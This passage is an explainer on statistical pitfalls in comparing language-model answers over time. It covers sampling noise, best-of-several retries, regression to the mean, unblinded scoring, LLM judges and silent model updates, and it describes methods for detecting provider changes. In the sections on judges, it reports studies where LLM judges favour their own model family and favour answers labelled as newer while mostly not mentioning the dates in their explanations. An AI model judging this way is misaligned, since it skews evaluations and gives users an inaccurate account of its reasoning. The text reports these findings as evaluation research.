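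Wang shows how much this matters with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For typical models that solve about half of them, the smallest significant difference depends on whether the analysis pairs the scores by question and whether it averages many answers to each question:

| Comparison of two models | Standard error (points) | Difference needed at the 5% level (points) |
|---|---|---|
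| Unpaired, one answer each | 6 | 11 |
| Unpaired, averaged | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, one answer each | 4 | 8 |
| Paired and averaged | 1–2 | 2–4 |

Either step alone leaves one kind of noise mostly in place, which is why doing both helps so much. Across many benchmarks, Wang found that prediction noise in paired comparisons is usually larger than data noise, so repeated runs are often worth doing. His data all come from tests with right and wrong answers. Models trained on similar text may also share default readings of ambiguous words, which would make pairing useful here too, but the benchmarks don't test this.

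### How sampling compares with the choice of model

In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) compared sampling variance with the differences between models. They ran each of 10 prompts 100 times on each of 12 models. All the prompts asked for uses for a plastic bottle. Some differed only in phrasing or spelling, while others added an example or told the model to act as a highly creative person. The researchers counted the ideas and used an automated system to rate their originality.

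| Share of variance (%) | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 36.4 | 4.2 |
| Model | 40.9 | 51.3 |
| Particular pairing of model and prompt | 12.1 | 10.8 |
| Sampling within one model and prompt | 10.6 | 33.7 |

The 10.8% is the remainder after subtracting the reported shares for the number of ideas from 100%. The manager used the same prompt both times, so the share due to the prompt doesn't apply to her. Excluding that share, sampling accounts for about 17% of the remaining variance in originality and about 35% of that in the number of ideas.

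Sampling probably matters more than this in the manager's case. The 12 models ranged from the 12-billion-parameter Mistral Nemo to Gemini 3 Pro, so differences between models explained a large share of the variation. Two successive models from one provider would probably differ less, leaving a bigger share to chance. A hit-or-miss score is also more sensitive to chance than an average over dozens of ideas, because one early draw can decide it.

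### How sampling noise differs between current models

Some current models vary far more than others at the same temperature. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) asked four current models to choose between a gamble and a sure payment. The gamble had a 50% chance of paying 20 game tokens and otherwise paid nothing. The sure payment ranged from 5 to 15 tokens, and each model saw each amount 50 times at a temperature of 1. From these choices, the researchers estimated each model's certainty equivalent, the sure payment it treats as equal in value to the gamble.

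They then measured what they call sampling stability as the standard deviation of this estimate, in tokens. It was 0.312 for Claude Opus 5, 0.034 for Grok 4.6, 0.030 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.002 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The paper mistakenly describes Opus 5 as "substantially more stable" than the others. A larger standard deviation means more variation, so Opus 5 was the least stable of the four, with a standard deviation about nine times that of Grok 4.6, the next highest. Elsewhere the paper correctly treats falling values across generations of OpenAI models as a sign of growing stability.

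The task helps explain the very low figures. Mikaelson and colleagues found that many recent models choose the option with the higher expected value. The gamble is worth 10 tokens on average, so a model that does this will take any larger sure payment and refuse any smaller one. Sampling therefore changes little, even at a temperature of 1. Opus 5 was more cautious and more sensitive to the setting of the choice.

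No such calculation settles the meaning of "senior". A model that gives the same answer to the gamble in almost every run might interpret "senior" as job rank in half its runs and as length of service in the other half, and Opus 5 might always choose the same meaning. To find out, the manager needs to run her own question repeatedly on each model.

### One ambiguous term or ambiguous terms in general

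Suppose the manager runs her question 1,000 times on each model and finds a clear improvement. She has good evidence that the improvement is real for this question and these records. If that is all she wants to know, prediction noise is the only kind of noise she has to deal with. But she has tested only one ambiguous term, so she can't conclude that the newer model is better at ambiguous terms in general.

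That conclusion would be an example of the fixed-effect fallacy, in which a researcher treats the particular items in a test as if they represented all items of that kind. Haase and colleagues take the idea from experimental psychology and apply it to people who judge a prompt by a single answer. The manager would be judging a whole class of words by one of them.

*Can We Count on LLMs?*, by Ball, Chen and Herley, shows that such generalisations can fail badly even on simple tasks. They gave GPT-4 problems such as counting the items in a list or multiplying two numbers, with enough trials to detect real differences. Its success at counting depended on the wording of the question, the length of the list, what the items were and what share of the list they made up. These effects were far larger than sampling could explain, so a precise success rate for one kind of list was weak evidence of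 the rate for another.

Some made-up figures show why more runs don't help. Suppose that the newer model's reading rate is five points higher on average, but the difference varies from term to term with a standard deviation of 30 points. If the manager tests *N* terms with *K* runs of each term on each model, the standard error of the average difference is at most:

√(0.30² / *N* + 0.5 / (*N* × *K*))

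The first part comes from the choice of terms, and the second from sampling. The 0.5 is the largest possible variance of a single run, 0.25, counted once for each model. Each row of this table uses 1,000 runs per model:

| Terms | Runs per term on each model | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 30.1 |
| 20 | 50 | 7.1 |
| 100 | 10 | 3.7 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 2.4 |

With one term, even an unlimited number of runs would leave the standard error at 30 points, six times the average improvement she is looking for. If she wants a general conclusion, she should use her runs to test more terms, though a few runs of each would still show her which readings are unstable. She also has to choose the terms without regard to how the older model did on them, or regression to the mean will make the newer model look better than it is.

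The measurements of noise are also narrow. Haase and colleagues used many models and prompts but only one object, the plastic bottle, and the four stability figures from Mikaelson and colleagues come from variations on a single gamble. The manager therefore can't take a standard allowance for chance from either study and subtract it from her own result.

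## Retries, selective reporting and unblinded scoring

If the manager asked once in June but five times in October, and remembers only the best October answer, she gave the newer model more chances. With five tries, the older model would probably have given her a good answer too.

### The best of several runs

If the reading rate is *p* and every run takes place in a fresh session, one run misses with probability 1 − *p*, and *k* independent runs all miss with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. Every other outcome includes at least one hit:

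P(at least one hit in *k* runs) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

With *p* = 0.3 and *k* = 5, this is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 0.83.

| Reading rate | 1 run | 3 runs | 5 runs | 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.999 |

If each attempt has a 30% chance of producing the intended reading, someone who asks once in June and up to five times in October has an 83% chance of getting it in October, even if the model and the context stay the same.

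These figures are the same whether she makes all five runs and keeps the best answer or stops at the first good one. But stopping early makes her record more misleading, because the good answer always comes last. Every success that takes more than one run then looks like gradual improvement, with one or more misses followed by a good answer.

Her short record also overstates the reading rate. If she keeps going until she gets a hit, her share of hits is 1 when the first run succeeds, 1/2 when the second does, and so on. This share averages −*p* ln *p* / (1 − *p*), which is about 0.52 when the true rate *p* is 0.3. Pooling everyone's runs removes the bias. If 1,000 people each stopped at their first hit or after five misses, they would get about 830 hits in about 2,770 runs, which is the correct rate of 30%.

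To avoid the problem, the manager should make all the runs she planned in her dated note, even if the first is a hit, and report every result. She should run both models the same number of times. If she gives each model five tries and counts only the best, she measures the chance of at least one hit in five tries instead of the reading rate, and the gap between the models can shrink. For example, reading rates of 0.3 and 0.5 would become 0.83 and 0.97.

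Checking for statistical significance after every run causes a similar problem, because each check is another chance of a false alarm. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) tested a common method of monitoring automated scoring, which repeats a test at the 5% significance level whenever a new observation arrives. The method raised a false alarm in 75% of the data streams in which nothing had changed.

If the manager can't fix the number of runs in advance, she needs a test designed for repeated checking. Li uses one that works like a series of bets, at fair odds, against the claim that nothing has changed. The bettor starts with one unit of money. If the claim is true, the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20, however often someone checks the total.

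### Choosing among versions and wordings

Selection also inflates graded scores. If a developer scores a model under *K* configurations and reports the best result, the expected inflation is:

E[max(*Z*₁, …, *Z*ₖ)] × σ

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, gives a formula for how much a score is inflated when only the best of several configurations is reported. The configurations can differ in prompt wording, temperature or the model that does the scoring. If their scores are normally distributed, the best of ten is on average about 1.54 standard deviations too high. In Messing's simulation, the inflation was 0.26 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Averaging over three scoring models reduced it by 30%, while averaging over eight prompt wordings reduced it by only 12%.

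Developers have done this on Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between answers from anonymous models. Messing cites evidence that Meta tested 27 private variants of Llama 4 there and published only the best score. He estimates that testing 27 variants inflates the best score roughly 40% more than testing ten, but his formula gives about 30%. In a simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), the best of 20 variants scored about 50 points above the family average of 1200. Part of such a gain is genuine if the variants differ in quality, but none of it is when the manager resubmits one prompt to one model.

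She might also reword her question between tries. *Prompt-Hacking* (2025) uses that term for changing prompts until the output supports the desired conclusion. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out that the selected result can survive a check, because rerunning the chosen configuration may well produce similar output. If the manager's fifth wording works in October and then in 100 further runs, she has shown that the newer model understands this wording, but the older model might have understood it too.

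A researcher can give the final wording to both models and report the wordings she discarded. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking* recommends the stricter safeguard of preregistering the analysis for the next model, since nobody can choose a configuration by trying it on a model that isn't out yet.

### Regression to the mean

Regression to the mean makes retries look better than they are when people rerun only the prompts that went badly. Suppose a company has 1,000 ambiguous questions, and the reading rate is 20% for half of them and 80% for the other half. On the first run, about 500 questions will miss, 400 from the harder half and 100 from the easier half. If staff rerun only these 500, they can expect 80 hits from each half, or 160 in total. Success on these questions appears to have risen from zero to 32%.

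Some of the first scores were low only because of bad luck, as with the pupils a school picks for coaching. If the staff reran the 500 hits instead, success would appear to fall from 100% to 68%. If they reran all 1,000 questions, they would get about 500 hits again.

The expected second score depends on the first score *x*, the average score μ and the correlation *r* between the scores of two runs:

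E(second score | first score = *x*) = μ + *r*(*x* − μ)

Here μ is 0.5 and *r* is 0.36, so a question that scored 0 has an expected second score of 0.32. The more the score depends on chance, the lower *r* is and the closer the expected second score is to the average. For graded scores the formula is an approximation, but a better answer will still tend to follow an unusually bad one.

The staff can measure this effect by rerunning the older model on the 500 questions as well. If the older model now gets 32% and the newer one gets 45%, only the 13-point difference can be credited to the newer model. The manager has the same problem on a small scale, because she noticed the word "senior" only when an answer got it wrong. She should leave that June answer out of the comparison and collect new answers from the older model.

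### Retrying in the same conversation

So far, each retry has taken place in a fresh session. If the manager types "No, that's wrong" under the list of department heads and asks again, the failed answer and her objection become part of the context. The second answer therefore has a different reading rate from the first, and the formula for independent runs no longer applies.

The rate can rise or fall depending on what she says. If she objects that she meant length of service, the next answer will almost certainly use that reading, but only because she has told the model what she meant. Saying "That's wrong" reveals less, though it still suggests that the answer should not use job rank again. If she just asks for another answer, the failed one may lead the model to repeat the same reading.

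There is some evidence of this kind of pull in models' judgements. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) cites a study by Kapetanovic and colleagues in which an earlier score for the same item anchored a model's new score. It also cites work by Temkit on 12 models, where earlier turns shifted judgements most on items the model was uncertain about. Neither study tested ambiguous words.

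Suppose the first run has a reading rate of 0.3, and the failed answer lowers it to 0.1 for every later run in the conversation. The chance of at least one hit in five runs is then 1 − 0.7 × 0.9⁴, or 54%, compared with 83% if the rate stayed at 0.3. If her objection instead raises the rate to 0.9, two runs give a 93% chance.

The manager should therefore count only the first answer in each conversation when she compares models. She can separately test how well each model responds to correction by giving both the same failed answer and the same objection.

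### Retries the user never sees

The software between a user and a model may resubmit a request without reporting it. A retry shouldn't favour any reading of an ambiguous term if it happens because the connection failed before an answer arrived. It can favour one if the software retries because of what the answer contains, for example a refusal or the wrong format.

Suppose the older model interprets "senior" as length of service, the intended reading, in 30% of runs and as job rank in 50%, and refuses to compare employees in the other 20%. If the software retries once after a refusal, the user sees the intended reading in 30% + 20% × 30% = 36% of cases. If it retries until it gets an answer, the figure is 30/80, or 37.5%. A provider that introduced unlimited retries between June and October would therefore raise the rate users see by 7.5 points without changing the model. The software might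 also send the retry to a different model, and the user would then credit one model with another's answer.

In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had pairs of models debate which of two answers was better, for up to three rounds of rebuttal. When the smallest model debated stronger ones, accuracy rose by about 0.3 between the first verdict and the last. But a hidden rule in the software recorded "A" whenever it could not read a first-round verdict, and nobody logged how often that happened. Some of the rise may therefore have come from replacing these default verdicts in later rounds rather than from the debate, and the researchers don't claim that debate caused it.

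Testers who call a model through their own software can switch off automatic retries, or log every attempt with its raw text, any error or refusal, and what the software did next. Sunkavalli (2026) kept verbatim records of all 110,571 calls in an essay-grading study, *LLM Judges as Raters*. A chatbot user usually can't see such a log. The manager can still count refusals as a separate category, but she is testing the model together with any retries she can't see.

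### Hiding which answer came later

The manager expects the October answer to be better, which may affect how she scores a borderline case. A model used as the scorer, called an LLM judge or autograder, can be biased in the same way. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) asked six older models to choose between two texts, one labelled as written in 1950 and the other in 2025, then swapped the labels without changing the texts. GPT-4o chose a given factual answer 30 percentage points more often when it had the newer label. With creative writing, the effect ranged from 9 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 71 for Claude 3 Haiku. Most of the models never mentioned the dates when they explained their choices.

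A gap of 75 years is a much stronger hint than the gap between June and October, and current judges may be harder to sway. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested five models from 2026 as judges, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Labelling answers with the names of strong or weak models had little effect on the judges' ratings, but emotional tone and padding still influenced them. The study did not test date labels.

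The shuffled, blind grading that Campbell and Stanley suggest for essays avoids this bias, whatever its size. A colleague can strip the dates and model names from the answers and give each a random code before the manager scores them. She may still recognise the newer model by the layout or style of its answers, so the colleague could show her only the names in each answer and the reason given for choosing them.

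### When the scoring rule changes

Blinding does not help if the scoring rule changes between batches. Suppose each model answers 20 times, and in both sets 6 answers use length of service, 4 mix it with job rank, and 10 use job rank alone. If the manager counts mixed answers as misses in June and hits in October, the reading rate rises from 30% to 50% although the two sets are equally good.

A rule written in advance may not cover every case. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports an unanticipated ambiguity in applying its preregistered decision rule. If this happens to the manager, she should decide how to score the new case before she knows which model produced the answer, then rescore both batches with the revised rule.

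The manager also has to recheck the hits, because if she rereads just the October misses, the October score can only go up. An earlier version of the audit in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity* gave a judge only the answers that had failed a strict test, so the audit could find answers that were wrongly failed but none that were wrongly passed. The later version covered every answer.

### Separating a better answer from a kinder grader

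Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, have developed a statistical method for checking graders while they compare models. The institute's *LLM judges on trial* explains the motivation: automated graders can prefer longer answers, certain styles and answers from their own model family. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, give the details. In a simple case with two graders and two models, the score depends on:

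η = β₀ + β₁*G* + β₂*M* + β₃(*G*, *M*)

η is an underlying quality scale, which the method converts into the probability of each possible score. *G* is +1 for one grader and −1 for the other, and *M* is +1 for the newer model and −1 for the older one. β₁ measures how much more generous one grader is, and β₂ measures how much better one model's answers are. β₃ captures extra credit a particular grader gives a particular model, such as when a judge favors its own output.

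The method can separate these effects only if the graders score answers from both models. Suppose an older judge scored the June answers and an updated judge scored the October ones. *G* and *M* would then have the same value for every answer, and we could estimate only the sum β₁ + β₂. Higher scores in October could come from a better model or a more generous judge. If both judges score both batches, the two effects can be estimated separately. Dubois and colleagues use only simulated scores, so their examples show how the method works but not how biased real graders are.

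### How much judges change when providers update them

Sunkavalli tested 12 judge models on 2,377 student essays. All five version changes systematically raised or lowered scores, by up to 133 points on the 1,000-point scale of Brazil's national secondary-school exam. An apparent improvement of that size could come entirely from a change in the judge's version.

The direction of the change is hard to predict. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had older and newer versions of three models score the same machine-learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Gemma 4 may have been stricter than Gemma 3, but the evidence was weak. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score but still wrote specific comments about each one, so someone who read only the comments would not have noticed the problem.

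Subtracting the average change in scores corrects for a judge that has become uniformly more lenient, but it can't restore the old ranking if the new judge ranks the answers differently. The subtraction also doesn't help when nearly every answer gets the same score. Zhang and Yang propose using about 200 calls to check which of these has happened before relying on the new judge.

Some updates matter less than this. When Yang, Hou and Yang compared successive releases of the MiniMax model on paired answers, accuracy changed by at most 0.022, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Deciding whether an answer uses job rank or length of service is also a narrower task than grading an essay, so judges will probably agree on most answers and differ on the mixed ones. In Messing's study, three judges who classified responses as safe or unsafe agreed on most items, but disagreement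 over particular borderline items still accounted for 44% of the total variance.

To detect a change in the judge, testers can have it periodically rescore a fixed set of answers that people have already scored. Since the answers stay the same, a lasting shift in their scores must come from the judge. In Li's experiments, this method detected a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs. Sunkavalli found that 20 essays were enough to detect four of his five shifts, while detecting the smallest took about 100.

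For the manager's comparison, it is simpler to have one judge version score both batches in the same session. If the provider withdraws that version, as happened to one of Sunkavalli's judges midway through his study, she can give both batches to another judge, provided she has kept the answers.

### Judges that prefer their own family

A judge may also favour answers from related models. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four families of open-weight models judge each other's answers in 9,312 comparisons. They took one family's answers at a time and compared the verdicts of different judges. Each family got more support from its own judge than from the others, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points and 6.7 on average. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others would be misleading, because its own family may simply write better answers.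 By that measure, Qwen looked strongly biased and Yi not at all.

The four families are all several generations old, and results for newer models vary too much for a standard correction to suit all of them. *CAREBench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 were modestly lenient towards their own families when acting as judges. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that earlier GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to their own families. But *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) measured how models treat their own answers and found that eight models favoured them, nine were biased against them and three were close to neutral.

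If the manager's two models come from the same provider, a judge's preference for that provider's models would raise both scores and partly cancel out in the comparison. The newer model might still gain more if the judge is more closely related to it. Awuni and colleagues found that judges tended to favor text that was easier for them to predict, and a closely related model's answers may be the easiest to predict.

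A judge from an unrelated model family reduces this risk. Asking the same judge several times and taking a majority vote does little, because it tends to repeat its mistakes. Five votes instead of one raised the accuracy of Yang, Hou and Yang's smallest judge only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Tone and length can also affect a judge's verdict on which answer is better, so the manager could instead ask it whether each answer selects people by age, job rank, length of service or some mixture. She could then check a sample of the classifications herself without knowing which model wrote each answer.

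## Model changes between runs, announced and unannounced

In October the manager picked a newer model from the menu, so she knows that the model changed. Users often can't tell, because a provider can replace a model without changing its name in the menu.

The served system is everything behind a model name that produces the answer. It includes the weights, the system prompt, the filters and tools, the amount of reasoning the provider allows, the rules that route requests to different models, and the software that runs the model. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) sort the possible changes into three layers in *Silent Updates*. The model layer covers the weights. The system layer covers what surrounds them, such as system prompts, filters and routing. The surface layer covers differences between a provider's chatbot and its API, the interface through which other programs send requests. They call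 an update silent if it materially affects what users see and the provider doesn't disclose it.

### How the system can change behind one name

A snapshot is a dated version of a model that the provider says it will not change. An alias is a name that points to whichever snapshot the provider currently recommends. When the provider points the alias at a new snapshot, everyone who uses the alias gets a different model without changing their own software. Abraham and Bucknall counted ten documented releases behind the alias "deepseek-chat" in nineteen months. DeepSeek listed these releases publicly, but a researcher who recorded only the alias would have no sign of a change.

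One name can also cover several models, with a router choosing which one answers each request. Suppose a stronger model has a reading rate of 80% for the manager's question and a weaker one has 20%. If the router sends a quarter of requests to the stronger model, users see a rate of 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2, or 35%. If the provider raises that share to three quarters, the rate becomes 65%, although neither model has changed. Fallback can have a similar effect, because another model answers when the first-choice model is overloaded or a filter blocks it. None of the providers in Abraham and Bucknall's sample disclosed in its API responses which route a request had taken.

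Other changes don't affect the weights. With a higher reasoning effort, the model writes out more working before it answers, so it has more chances to notice that the staff records list joining dates but no job grades. With a web search tool, it might find the company's published definition of "senior". A new system prompt instruction to keep answers short might stop it from listing all three readings.

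The system prompt is part of the context because the model receives it as text, but the provider controls it and may rewrite it on the day a new model comes out. If the manager compares two chatbots, any effect of differences between their system prompts adds to the apparent effect of changing the model. Through an API, she can give both models the same system prompt, although the provider may still add its own text.

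Providers can also change how they run the weights. Quantisation stores them with fewer digits, which makes the model cheaper to run but slightly changes its logits. Bugs can do more damage. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes infrastructure bugs at Anthropic that degraded Claude's answers for weeks in 2025 before anyone detected them and, at their peak, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. If every affected request produced a miss, and the reading rate was otherwise 50%, users would see 42%, and fixing the bug would look like an eight-point improvement in the model.

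| What changes | Can it raise capability? | Possible effect on the reading of "senior" |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot behind an alias | Yes, though it can also lower it | Better use of clues, or a different default |
| Routing or fallback | Yes, for requests that reach a stronger model | Depends on which model answers |
| Reasoning effort | Yes, with the same weights | More chances to check the records |
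| Web search and other tools | Yes, by supplying information or functions | May find the company's definition |
| System prompt | Mostly alters behaviour | May favour a reading or discourage questions |
| Filters | No | May replace an answer with a refusal |
| Quantisation | No, and it may lower it | May tip a close choice between readings |
| Repair of a bug | Only restores what was lost | Removes misses that the bug caused |

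Several companies can also offer the same weights, because anyone can download an open-weight model and sell access to it. Li, He and colleagues (2026) counted 23 providers of DeepSeek-V3.1 in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* The researchers, who work for a company that routes requests among such providers, treat each provider's version as a separate service with its own speed, price and context length limit. A provider with a low limit might cut off part of the staff records. The study covers cost and performance but does not establish whether the answers are equally good. Abraham and Bucknall give two examples of differences that could affect answers. Microsoft's Azure applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own API does not, and Together AI publishes the numerical precision at which it runs gpt-oss-120b, while Groq does not.

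### Changed behaviour and changed capability

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared versions of ChatGPT on several benchmarks. The study became the standard reference for the idea that a model can change without notice, although the versions it compared were announced as different, as Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025). Narayanan and Kapoor replied to the 2023 study that a change in behaviour is not the same as a change in capability.

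Capability is what a model can do with a suitable prompt, and behaviour is what it does with a particular one. Suppose a new version starts putting formatting marks around the computer code it writes. A test that runs the answer unedited will now fail, though the model programs as well as before. Someone who looked only at the test score would report a loss of ability, but the score would not change if the marks were removed first.

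If the provider adds a sentence to the system prompt about interpreting workplace terms by length of service, the rate at which the model chooses the manager's reading could rise from near zero to near 100%, with the same weights and no gain in capability.

System prompts can change without the provider intending it. According to Chauvin and colleagues, the version of Grok on the social network X ran with a modified system prompt in three incidents in 2025. The company blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the third.

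### How fast models replace one another

New models are released so often that an experiment is unlikely to keep using the same one unless the experimenter deliberately fixes it. GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite measure of language model performance, for about a year. Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and the lead has since changed 17 times, with models holding it for a median of about seven weeks, as The Decoder reports in *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, at just over three months.

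The manager left about four months between her runs, longer than any model since GPT-4 has led the index. The lead passes between companies, however, so a customer of one provider will see fewer changes. The index also measures general performance, so a higher score may bring little or no improvement on ambiguous questions without clues. Still, anyone who always uses the best available model and compares answers about three months apart is almost certainly comparing different models.

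### What providers promise about snapshots

A developer can avoid many of these changes by naming a snapshot instead of an alias. All nine API providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined offered dated or otherwise versioned names. Five documented names that a developer can pin so that requests keep going to the same version. Only two published a list of the snapshots their aliases currently point to. Anthropic says its model names since the Claude 4.6 generation are fixed snapshots, even though they no longer contain a date, and warns that its aliases "update over time". Google says the automatically updated Gemini alias on its cloud service always points to the latest stable model.

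These promises about snapshots are useful, but they don't necessarily cover the filters, system prompt or inference software around the model. An API response may name a snapshot, but Abraham and Bucknall found no provider whose public information allowed anyone to verify that the system behind the name was the one described in its safety evaluation. Setting the temperature to zero or fixing the seed doesn't stop the provider from replacing the model.

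Their example is GPT-5. OpenAI's published safety report gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while developers can request a snapshot dated 7 August 2025. The report does not identify which snapshot produced the results, so a user cannot tell whether the model answering her is the one that was tested.

*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* describes a similar audit of public documentation from 13 providers, seven that develop models and six that host them. None met its full standard, a chain of custody, which requires a version name for the model that was evaluated, a version name that users can see when the model answers, and a clear account of when a change in behaviour leads to a new evaluation or limits the old claims. The researchers also ran four small tests, one of which repeated deterministic probes over 30 days. Behaviour varied with time, language,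 type of response and hosting company, but they could not attribute the variation to any one cause because nothing tied the served system to a specific version.

Both audits concern what providers disclose, so they don't show that any provider broke a promise about a snapshot. One person scored *Silent Updates*, and a co-author checked the scores against the evidence. Some of the counts may therefore be open to argument, but the researchers probably didn't overlook evidence against the main absence they reported, since they searched specifically for counterexamples.

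They did find one company, Replicate, that had solved much of the problem. Replicate hosts other developers' models and identifies each version by a hash, a short code calculated from the version's contents that changes if the contents change. Old versions remain available under their codes, so a tester who writes down the code in June can request the identical version in October.

The manager has none of this when using a chatbot. None of the seven providers that had both a chatbot and an API disclosed which dated snapshot the chatbot was using. A provider's list of changes may not help either. Eight of the nine API providers published one, but most entries were about new models and prices, and few described changes in the behaviour of existing models.

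### Testing for a change from outside

Without a promise that anyone can check, a tester can look for a change in the output. The procedure starts before the change happens:

1. Choose some fixed prompts, called probes.
2. Send each probe many times and record the answers or their probabilities.
3. Send the same probes again later, with the same settings.
4. Test whether the two sets of results differ by more than chance would explain.

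The last step is a two-sample test. A common version is the permutation test, which needs few assumptions about how the results vary. Suppose the average result differs by 0.30 between June and October. The tester pools the results, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and recalculates the difference. If only 8 of 1,000 random splits produce a difference of 0.30 or more, the *p*-value is 0.008. A difference this large would be unlikely if the date had no effect, so the tester concludes that the system has changed.

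Benchmarks are an expensive way to detect model changes. One project, DailyBench, tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Benchmarks also discard a lot of information by scoring each answer only as right or wrong. Chauvin and colleagues instead used log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities a model assigns to possible next tokens. Some APIs return these alongside the text, and they can shift slightly even when the chosen token stays the same.

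Their probe is the single letter "x", and they ask for one token in reply. They repeat the request and average the log-probability of each token that appears in the returned lists. If *a*ᵢ is the average for token *i* in the first set and *b*ᵢ is the average in the second, the difference between the sets is:

S = (1/*n*) Σᵢ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|

Here *n* is the number of tokens. Log-probabilities fluctuate on a shared server even when the model is unchanged, because of the rounding and batching described earlier. The researchers therefore apply a permutation test to S instead of expecting identical values.

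To measure accuracy, they made 290 altered copies of five open-weight models, some heavily damaged and others given one step of extra training. They report each method's AUC, the chance that it scores a changed model higher than an unchanged one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Log-probability tracking reached 0.915, a set of 100 algebra questions 0.878, and Model Equality Testing (MET), an earlier method that compares the text of answers, 0.670. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly sampling for a year would cost $0.14 with log-probabilities, $332 with the algebra questions and $146 with MET.

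The researchers then followed 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months. An endpoint is one model as offered by one provider. To limit false alarms from repeated checking, they counted a change only when S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models.

None of the 37 suspected changes was at OpenAI, where the researchers followed 19 endpoints for a combined 6.9 years. That supports the idea that OpenAI's snapshots are fairly stable, although a true rate of up to about 0.4 changes per endpoint per year would be compatible with seeing none. The rate across all endpoints was 0.86 per endpoint per year. No provider confirmed any of the changes. When the researchers asked about earlier cases, two companies declined to give details and two did not reply. One of the 37 was probably a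 superficial change in how the software turns tokens into text.

### Using near-ties as probes

Most endpoints do not return log-probabilities. On OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many providers, only 23% of the reachable endpoints did. For the rest, Chauvin and colleagues developed a method in 2026 that needs only the text. It looks for prompts where two tokens have almost the same logit, which makes answers vary at temperature zero. The researchers call these prompts border inputs. A tiny change in the weights can make the model return the same one of the two tokens every time.

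Some researchers check for model changes by sending many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeping those that produce more than one answer. They then send each of these prompts 50 times to record how often each answer appears. Later they send five of the prompts three times each and compare the new answers with the record. If a prompt used to produce two answers about equally often and now always produces one, the system has probably changed.

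One prompt would not be enough, because if two answers are equally likely, three new draws will all be the same in a quarter of cases even when nothing has changed. Combining the five prompts reduces this problem. On altered copies of nine models, the method had an AUC of 0.9, and hourly monitoring cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. The closest competing method that also needed only text, a version of MET at temperature zero, reached 0.88 for $67.

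The team monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. One matched Together AI's public list of changes, where the company reported redirecting requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a 14-billion-parameter one. A user who sent the manager's question before and after the switch would have tested two models under one name. The eight changes amount to about 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the earlier study, but the team chose cheap endpoints, and the two methods use different thresholds.

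In a wider search of 131 endpoints, the researchers found border inputs at 78% of them. They could not use the method at two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the first token the user sees there is not the first one the model produced. Many current reasoning models hide their reasoning, so this limit matters beyond those two endpoints.

Contracts can also limit testing. Six of the nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall studied either restrict benchmarking explicitly or have rules against competitive use that could be read as restricting it. The manager is very unlikely to break such a rule by repeating a question about her staff, but a company that monitors rival services for its customers might.

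### When only some requests go to another model

These methods test for a change that affects most requests, but a provider might send only one request in ten to a cheaper model, and a few probes could easily miss that. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a test designed for this case. The test requires the weights of the model that the provider claims to serve, so it works for open-weight models, but an outsider can't use it on Claude or GPT.

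The tester sends 200 ordinary prompts and runs the claimed model locally to calculate how surprising each returned answer is. For an answer of several tokens, the score is:

*z* = Σ(*s*ₜ − *h*ₜ) / √Σ*v*ₜ

The surprisal *s*ₜ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the claimed model gave to token *t*. The mean and variance of the surprisal expected at that point are *h*ₜ and *v*ₜ. An answer from the claimed model should usually have a *z* near zero, while an answer from another model may have a high *z* because it contains several words that the claimed model would rarely produce.

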